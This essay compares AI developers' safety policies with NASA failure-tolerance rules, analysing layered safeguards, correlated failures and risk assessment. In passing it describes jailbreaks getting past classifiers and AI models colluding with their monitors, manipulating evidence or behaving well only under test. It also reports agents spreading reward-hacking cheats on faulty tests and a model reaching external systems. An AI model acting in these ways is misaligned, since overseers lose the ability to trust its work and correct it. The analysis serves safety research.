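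In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic explains that it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" for future models. It now thinks a developer should make a "strong argument" about the risk. For a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

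NASA made a similar change in 2008 but kept a minimum number of failures that a spacecraft must tolerate. Anthropic's minimum is a promise to maintain or improve its existing protections against known weapons, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI models that screen for dangerous content. The "strong arguments" are recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet the one on known weapons but will not commit to following all of them if other companies don't, because it worries that if careful companies pause while others continue, the least careful will determine the pace of AI development.

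A safety argument can succeed with few safeguards or none. Anthropic also recommends that developers show their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first, this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations", since a model that cannot carry out the sabotage needs no monitor to stop it. A rule requiring three layers of safeguards would treat that model the same as a far more dangerous one. For more capable models, Anthropic expects a combination of restricted access, monitoring, and evidence about what the model can do and tends to do.

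In its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to deploy highly capable models until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Staff identify the plausible ways a model could cause such harm and assign safeguards to each. They then decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform.

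For deliberate misuse, OpenAI must address every plausible known route to severe harm with "one or more" of three claims:

- Users cannot get the model to help, even with a jailbreak, a trick for getting around its refusals.
- Monitoring stops or catches malicious users before they do an unacceptable amount of harm.
- The people who have access will not misuse the model in this way.

The policy therefore requires only one claim, although OpenAI is free to combine all three and has good reason to. Suppose OpenAI offered a model only to vetted laboratories and relied entirely on the third claim. If one laboratory had a malicious employee, the argument would contain no other protection, which in NASA's terms is zero failure tolerance.

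The policy does require OpenAI to use "multiple defensive barriers" for security, which includes protecting the models from theft. Examples include guarded data centers, separated networks and encryption, but the policy does not specify how many barriers are required. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle more broadly, also without a number: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy."

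Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from levels of capability. *Frontier Safety*, a summary of its approach, says the company prepares plans for reducing severe risks when a model reaches those levels. This is the usual pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an older survey, found safeguards for deployed models in all 12 company policies it covered and protection for model weights in 11.

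A policy could instead limit the probability of harm, as NASA does for Commercial Crew. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a numerical limit on catastrophic risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 policy, says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Anthropic's test of whether a catastrophe becomes "significantly more likely" has the same weakness.

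Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such an argument. Its case on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". That wording may describe the uncertainty honestly, but readers can interpret it very differently. A reader who takes "somewhat likely" to mean 60% would expect the safeguards to fail in 40% of such cases, twice as many as a reader who takes it to mean 80%.

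### Whether safeguards must be independent

Both companies look for evidence that their safeguards work, but neither has a general requirement to show that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose a model's training stops 99 of every 100 harmful requests, and a filter tested separately also stops 99 of every 100. If the two fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets through. If the same requests defeat both, 1 in 100 gets through, the same as without the filter.

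OpenAI's examples of evidence mostly concern one kind of safeguard at a time, such as how many harmful requests a monitor detects, how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts testers can create without detection. The 2025 revision dropped an earlier method, which reran capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. OpenAI called that approach flawed, and a fixed set of tests is a poor substitute for a determined attacker, but it did test the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI now accounts for the combined effect in an estimate of the remaining risk, but prescribes no method for making that estimate.

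Two provisions come closer to the problem of shared failure. OpenAI considers that a model could undermine its own safeguards, for example by colluding with the AI models that supervise it. If a highly capable model has this ability or tendency, the case for its safety must still hold. Anthropic warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and analysts would then have to consider carefully whether those systems had manipulated the evidence. In either case, one untrustworthy model could defeat several safeguards that look separate.

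### Who decides, and what happens when a safeguard fails

The companies mostly judge their own safeguards, as the table shows.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Internal advice | Comments from staff on each Risk Report | Recommendations from a Safety Advisory Group |
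| Role of the board | Must approve if the case depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose | A committee oversees decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Outside review | Required for some reports on the most capable models | At OpenAI's discretion, if suitable testers are available |
| A safeguard stops working as described | Report the change and try to prevent a lasting, significant increase in risk | Check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient |

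OpenAI's leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. NASA's Technical Authorities have a stronger position, since a program cannot make a safety exception without them.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their disagreements but cannot block a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. A separate outside check, roughly once a year, covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

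Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the April 2026 update as an improvement overall. However, it calls the new governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has an equivalent of NASA's traditional flight rule, which ends a mission when a vital function loses its last backup. If a jailbreak defeats a filter and leaves only account monitoring, for instance, the model does not automatically go offline. The company has to decide whether the remaining protection is enough, and it may be losing customers in the meantime.

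Companies sometimes pause training or releases voluntarily. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behavior. An unreleased model had gained access to external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety measures could keep up.

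OpenAI's policy has one firm stop: if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that the Astra model was the first to reach that level, in cybersecurity, and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the "Critical" level and which safeguards are adequate.

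A company can also remove a safeguard that still works. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. With extra approval, Anthropic may likewise consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. NASA's minimum failure tolerance does not depend on what other spacecraft do.

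OpenAI is rewriting its policy. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run for a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Such a rule would bring OpenAI's approach closer to Anthropic's.

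### What the laws add

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets legal requirements. Under California's law, the document sets out how the company assesses, manages and reduces catastrophic risks. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, it is a public summary of how the company handles systemic risks and protects its models from cyberattack. The Code comes closest to setting a limit on risk, because companies that sign it must define an acceptable level of risk and keep within it, although they choose the criteria themselves.

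The state laws focus on disclosure and oversight. California already requires published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. From January 2027, New York will require large developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois goes further on oversight and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

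Audits could make layered safeguards more credible if auditors checked that each layer exists and performs as described. To do this, they would need to know the system better than NASA's reviewers knew Starliner. They would have much less to check if a company had promised only that its safeguards would be sufficient.

### Counting Anthropic's four layers

Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes an October 2024 plan for preventing misuse, particularly misuse to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The plan has "four main layers", each meant to catch misuse that gets past the earlier ones. Anthropic called the description non-binding, and the safeguards were still under development.

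| Layer | How it works | Evidence in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Staff vet partners who need different safeguards, such as safety testers | Two vetting criteria, but no results |
| Real-time classifiers | AI models screen requests and answers as they appear, and the system can intervene | A plan for regular updates, but no error rates |
| Asynchronous monitoring | A cheap model scans conversations afterward and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model | An example of the process, but no detection rates |
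| Jailbreak detection and response | Staff find new jailbreaks, fix the weakness and retrain the classifiers | A procedure, but no response times |

Under NASA's counting rules, this would probably not qualify as tolerance for three failures. The access controls exist partly to let trusted partners use the model with weaker safeguards, so for those partners vetting replaces some of the other protection. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, and vetting adds no further barrier for them.

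The last two layers work mainly after the model has answered, so they resemble the emergency equipment that NASA leaves out of its count. The comparison is imperfect because making a weapon takes many steps, so catching someone after the first answer could still prevent an attack. But if a single answer supplied the crucial information, detection might come too late.

The fourth layer also depends on the third. Anthropic expected to learn of new jailbreaks from the asynchronous classifiers or from its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to find weaknesses. If the classifiers miss a jailbreak, the response team cannot fix it until somebody else reports it. Similarly, the real-time filters are updated partly with data from the monitoring system. These links should help the safeguards improve, but they also let a blind spot in one layer persist in the others.

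Even the number four depends on how Anthropic grouped its safeguards. Under OpenAI's three claims about misuse, the access controls belong to trust-based access and the other three layers to monitoring, so the same safeguards would count as two. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, uses categories that include access control and "detection and intervention", which would probably also give two. Training the model to refuse, which is not among Anthropic's four, would add one more under either scheme.

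OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, applies defense in depth to three stages: research, use inside the company and release to outside users. These stages don't count as three layers against the same harm, because only the research safeguards apply to a model that escapes during training, and only the release safeguards apply to a criminal using the public product.

Some safeguards within the research stage back each other up. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The isolation and the automatic stop are two layers of protection against a model escaping to the internet. The manual stop is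 a possible third, but if staff learn of an escape only from that monitoring, one missed detection would leave both stops untriggered.

In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal for testing one of its layers, the chemical and biological weapons classifiers: to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for this and compared it with bounties run against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early. Better testing should help Anthropic fix weaknesses before attackers find them. But the goal measured how well the testers find jailbreaks, so meeting it does not establish how many attacks the classifiers stop, or whether the monitoring behind them would catch the rest.

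## Whether NASA's reasons for changing the rule hold for AI safeguards

NASA could stop requiring two-failure tolerance everywhere because it had other ways to judge whether a spacecraft was safe enough. AI developers who argue about risk instead of counting safeguard layers have only some of these. The table compares NASA's position with theirs. The comparison is an interpretation, since NASA's documents deal only with spacecraft.

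| What NASA could rely on | Position of AI developers |
|---|---|
| Records of past failures | Many test results, but few detailed records of serious harm |
| Hardware that engineers could test part by part | Safeguards they can test, but models without parts that have known failure rates |
| Estimates of common-cause failure | No standard estimate |
| A fixed minimum | None in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy |
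| No credit for emergency systems | No equivalent rule in either policy |
| Separately funded officials who must agree to exceptions | Final decisions by company executives |

### Failure data, tests and oversight

To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than 1 attack in 1,000, AI developers need about 3,000 test attacks without a miss. They can run these far more easily than NASA could fly 3,000 missions. But the result holds only for attacks like those in the test, and only until the developer changes the system.

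There is much less data on real harm from AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that incident databases often lack detail about which AI tools or abilities contributed to an incident. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, also found too little data on AI-linked harm to check their risk models properly.

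Testing individual parts is harder too. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with a power grid. Engineers can estimate a grid's reliability by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers. A neural network has no comparable parts, and retraining can change how it behaves. NASA's tests also missed important conditions, as Starliner's thrusters showed, but a thruster's design doesn't change between testing and flight.

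For Ares I, analysts could estimate common-cause failures from decades of Shuttle records, but no such estimate exists for AI. Jackson and colleagues found that most current AI risk models assume their inputs are independent, an assumption that is rarely justified.

OpenAI's policy lists possible safeguards for highly capable models, but the list is not a minimum requirement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company 50% for how precisely it defines these measures and notes that it does not explicitly commit to using them. OpenAI also lets a safety argument rely on monitoring alone, even though monitoring can work more like emergency equipment than a backup.

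NASA's Technical Authorities can block a safety exception, but they still work for the agency. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a stronger arrangement for AI. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance.

### How shared misses add up

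Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, 1 request in 1,000 gets past all three. If a tenth of each safeguard's misses have a cause that defeats all three, the beta-factor model gives

0.1 × 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.1)³ ≈ 0.0107

or about 1 in 93. A fourth safeguard of the same kind improves this only to about 1 in 99. Two safeguards that each miss 10% and are fully independent let through 1 in 100, so they do slightly better than the original three. A policy that counted layers would rank them the other way around.

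Safeguards can miss the same harmful requests because developers built them from the same base model, trained them on the same examples or relied on the same team to imagine possible attacks. Safeguards with no component in common can also miss the same requests, because some requests are harder to recognize than others.

In an invented example, 10% of harmful requests are hard to recognize. Each of three safeguards misses 55% of the hard requests and 5% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if the safeguards miss requests independently of each other within each group, about 1 in 60 harmful requests gets past all three, and nearly all of those are hard ones. A fourth safeguard that also misses many hard requests would help less than one that recognizes them easily.

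### Evidence that AI systems fail together

Engineers met this problem in ordinary software long before they built layered AI safeguards. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In a more recent study by Nogueira and colleagues, twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Diversity helped, but combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

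Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models. They used three sets of data:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions
- ratings by 20 models of how well résumés fitted jobs, for 1,800 pairs

In the set of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third of the time if they had chosen at random. In the set of 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design tended to agree more, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Buying a monitor from another supplier may therefore provide less independence than it seems, especially if both suppliers' models are very capable.

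These percentages show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They don't show how often both are wrong about the same question, so they are not estimates of β. The distinction matters less when one model grades another, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI graders overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, particularly models from the same company.

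They also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. With independent random choices, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of this agreement may be justified, since an unsuitable applicant should fail with several employers. But the result shows that there can be far fewer independent chances than decision-makers.

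*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reports that stacked safeguards tend to miss the same cases more often than they would if their failures were independent.

### Alignment methods with the same weaknesses

Layers can also share weaknesses when they are methods for training a model to behave safely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, checked seven such methods against seven conditions that might defeat them:

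- Companies are unwilling to accept the method's cost or loss of performance.
- AI abilities become extreme or improve in sudden jumps.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- AI systems collude.
- Training on one narrow harmful task makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Checking work is not much easier than doing it.
- Safe behavior in training does not carry over to new situations.

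The table gives the number of conditions to which they judged each method vulnerable.

| Method | How it is meant to work | Vulnerabilities out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| AI feedback | An AI model rates the answers using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
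| Debate | AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Engineers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and the combined result trains a stronger one | 2 |

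Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the easiest methods to add to current models, but all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions. A developer who used them together would still have no method that resisted any of the five. Debate and representation engineering share only one clear vulnerability, which is that safe behavior may fail to carry over. On this analysis, two different methods would protect against more conditions than three similar ones, if developers can make them work together.

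Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory. They reasoned about the methods instead of testing them, and did not estimate how likely each condition is. Some of their judgments are unsettled. For example, their table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but their text says it may be prone to both. They did not analyze monitoring and other controls that work after training, but consider them promising additions because they differ from the methods in the study.

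### Failures that spread between agents

A failure can also spread from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents from six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

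In one experiment, agents could read their teammates' code and see whether the system had accepted it. Only 4% cheated when all of that code was honest, but 94% did after seeing an accepted cheat. At these rates, if three agents worked in turn and each saw the previous agent's accepted code, all three would cheat about 1 time in 28. If each agent had an independent 4% chance of cheating, all three would cheat about 1 time in 16,000.

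An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not stop cheating from spreading. 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, nearly always one marked as rejected. The reviewer would look almost perfect if judged only by the share of cheats it caught. A better safeguard might also have hidden the rejected code from the other agents.

Warnings worked better in some conditions. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. With one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and with two warnings, 2 did. But after the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

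Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In another experiment, an accepted cheat on one problem also led to more cheating on the next, but this effect mostly disappeared when a new agent continued the work from written notes alone.

These percentages show that two AI systems can become less independent after deployment if one reads the other's work, which testing each system alone would miss. They do not predict how often layered safeguards would fail together, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and the agents were doing the work rather than guarding against harm.

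### Attackers and models that react

Failure rates describe events that happen without anyone trying to cause them. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, excludes sabotage from the "events" covered in a proposed rule on airliner safety assessments. *Standard Specification for Failure Tolerance for Occupant Safety of Suborbital Vehicles* also excludes malicious attacks on software. Both documents treat deliberate attacks as a separate problem, but such attacks are the main problem in AI misuse.

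Unlike a failing valve, an attacker can choose the best moment, keep trying until something works, and then tell others. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every safeguard, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 690 tries. At 1 in 93, it would take about 65. Someone who learned from each failure would need fewer. The average share of test requests that get through therefore doesn't show how many determined attackers will succeed.

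AI developers have some advantages that spacecraft designers lack. They can close an attacker's account, which limits the number of attempts, and repair a weakness for every user at once. A crew in orbit cannot replace most of its hardware. But these advantages depend on detecting the attack, so if the monitoring system misses it, several defenses can be weakened together.

The problem changes again if the model reacts to its safeguards. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system may discover and exploit ways of failing that its assessors did not anticipate. They compare modeling such a system to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic during operation. Last month's measurements of the failure rate and of the share of failures that the safeguards have in common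 may then be a poor guide to next month.

### Attempts at PRA for AI

Several groups are nevertheless adapting probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to AI. Murray and colleagues propose a method with six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. Divide each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a successful attack.
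3. Estimate the risk with little or no help from AI.
4. Choose evidence about the AI model's abilities, such as scores on a cybersecurity test.
5. Ask experts how far those abilities would change each part of the estimate.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that gives a range of possible damage.

In a hypothetical case, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised the success rate to 2%, the expected damage would double. A safeguard could lower the success rate or the number of attempts, and analysts could compare the benefits of different safeguards.

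Murray and colleagues also argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no increase appears, reviewers can investigate. Anthropic's test of whether a catastrophe becomes "significantly more likely" gives reviewers less to check.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of precise probabilities because some of the harms have no precedent. Assessors trace paths from an AI system's abilities to harm in society, then assign each path a band for likelihood and another for severity. The bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they make it harder to compare two safeguards when both leave the risk in the same band.

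Many of the numbers in these methods come from expert judgment. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, 272 experts gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, if current trends continued. These estimates cover whole areas of risk, so they don't show whether one company's filter is good enough.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls risk modeling for frontier AI "nascent" compared with practice in other safety-critical industries. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain several difficulties. A model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and analysts seldom have the data to estimate all those relationships. Most models also describe a fixed attack against a fixed defense, while real attackers and defenders change tactics.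 Because the models cover only some scenarios, their totals may be better treated as lower bounds on the risk.

Some researchers use AI models in place of scarce human experts to estimate risk. That could introduce another shared weakness, since the model might resemble the system it is assessing and have the same blind spots.

There is no record of AI catastrophes to check the models' results against, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Jackson and colleagues still think imperfect models could help people choose between safeguards, because even when models disagree about the total damage, they can agree about which safeguard reduces it most. Altair's engineers used their risk estimates in much the same way, but the Shuttle's history showed that the ranking can also be wrong when some estimates are further off than others.

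### Layers, a risk case or both

Nuclear regulators had a similar argument in the 1990s. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards describes two views in *The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999). "Structuralists" keep asking what would happen if a barrier failed, and require some protections, such as a containment building, however unlikely the accident. "Rationalists" calculate the risk, then add defenses to make up for what the calculation leaves uncertain.

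The case for requiring a set number of safeguard layers in AI starts from distrust of risk estimates. Ee and colleagues argue that layers provide a buffer against uncertainty, since complex AI systems can fail or be attacked in unpredictable ways. *Dark Speculation* (2025) supports this distrust by arguing that analysts cannot list all the catastrophes they would need to assign probabilities to, though it does not propose a layer count. Layers are also easier to audit than a risk estimate, as failure counts are for spacecraft.

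But a company can raise its safeguard count by splitting one safeguard into two or adding a weak one. In an extreme example from Dung and Mai, ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in 10 billion cases if they were independent. If their failures coincided perfectly, they would all fail together 10% of the time, ten times as often as one technique with a 1% failure rate. Counting layers therefore cannot remove the need to estimate risk, because someone still has to judge how independent the layers are.

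In their paper, members of the nuclear committee wrote that the structuralist approach had served the industry well, but had sometimes imposed an excessive burden and missed important accident sequences that PRA later revealed. An AI rule could likewise lead developers to spend effort on a third filter while nobody examined a different route to the harm.

Supporters of a risk case would require developers to show that the whole system is safe enough, however many safeguards it has. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that an explicit argument helps outsiders find its flaws and lets developers use whatever methods suit a particular system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) proposes improving safety cases by drawing on established practice in other safety-critical fields. The weakness of counting safeguards is that, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026),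 "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

The main danger is that a developer writes a persuasive safety case and stops looking for problems. Touzet and colleagues, drawing on work by Leveson, warn that safety cases can lead people to favor evidence of safety and leave plausible failures unexamined. They recommend building detailed accident scenarios first, then using the results as evidence in the case. Even then, the people choosing the scenarios may work for a company that wants to release the model.

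The remaining option is to keep a minimum and also require a risk case, as NASA does. Touzet and colleagues reviewed the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries and found that all five combine fixed safety requirements with estimates of risk. They want AI governance to do the same. Ideally, their fixed requirement would be for developers to prove that their AI systems are safe, which is stronger than a layer count, but they acknowledge that current models are too opaque for that.

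The nuclear committee's members reached a similar compromise. They would keep required layers of protection at the highest level and let risk analysis guide the details. They saw this as a practical step, and expected the rationalist approach to provide the stronger foundation once PRA had improved. They would still prescribe a defense for hazards missing from the analysis. For example, fire assessments did not include smoke damage, so the members would require barriers against smoke.

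Another argument for a minimum extends the spacecraft calculation, though none of these authors makes it. Suppose a developer believes that a filter misses 1 attack in 10,000, but it actually misses 1 in 10. Adding a second safeguard that also misses 1 in 10, and shares a tenth of its misses with the filter, reduces the combined miss rate to about 1 in 55. A third reduces it only to 1 in 93, so the second safeguard provides most of the protection against a badly wrong estimate. If half the misses are shared, though, the second safeguard reduces the rate only to about 1 in 19.

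A minimum also has drawbacks. Companies may treat it as a target, and applying it to harmless models would waste effort. A policy could avoid some of this by requiring two layers only when a model has a dangerous ability, and by counting only layers shown to be somewhat independent. With those limits, the combined approach seems the most defensible for now. NASA kept some fixed requirements because it could not validate its risk analysis, and AI developers have even less evidence to validate theirs.

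### Rules an AI policy could borrow

The table adapts six of NASA's rules and practices. The AI versions are suggestions, not existing requirements.

| For spacecraft | Possible rule for AI |
|---|---|
| Each string can perform the function alone. | Each layer counted must be able to prevent the harm alone. |
| Parts that one fault can disable count as one. | Safeguards that share a base model or a source of warnings count as one, unless tests show that they miss different attacks. |
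| Emergency equipment does not count toward failure tolerance. | Emergency shutdown and incident response do not count as layers, though they can lower the estimated risk. |
| The crew heads home after losing the last backup. | The company restricts the dangerous ability until a second layer works again. |
| Faults in critical systems trigger an alert. | Each safeguard triggers an alarm when it stops working, even if the model still appears normal. |
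| Exceptions need the agreement of separately funded officials. | People outside the product team's budget and chain of command must agree to a release with fewer layers. |

The rule about alerts comes from NASA's current standard, which covers faults as well as complete failures. Without an alert, a filter that crashes and lets every request through could go unnoticed, because users would still receive answers.

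NASA counts an early return to Earth using the spacecraft's normal systems toward failure tolerance, but not an escape from an exploding rocket. By analogy, a company could count a reliable procedure for withdrawing a model when tests show that a safeguard has weakened, because the withdrawal happens before an attack. It could not count an emergency shutdown after an attack has begun.

To make safeguards more independent, a policy could borrow from *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI agents within the law. The proposal separates safeguards across different mechanisms, models and organizations. Two language models from different companies would differ in model and organization but might still make the same mistakes. A language model and a fixed limit on what an agent can access would also differ in mechanism.

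Developers could then test the layers on the same attacks and report how many get past both. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1,000 of 10,000 test attacks. If their misses were independent, about 100 attacks would get past both. If 500 do, the monitor stops only half of what the filter misses, although it stops 90% of attacks overall. In the beta-factor model, about 47% of each layer's misses would then come from a common cause. This would give developers an estimate of common-cause failure for those attacks, and they could examine the 500 to find out what defeated both layers.
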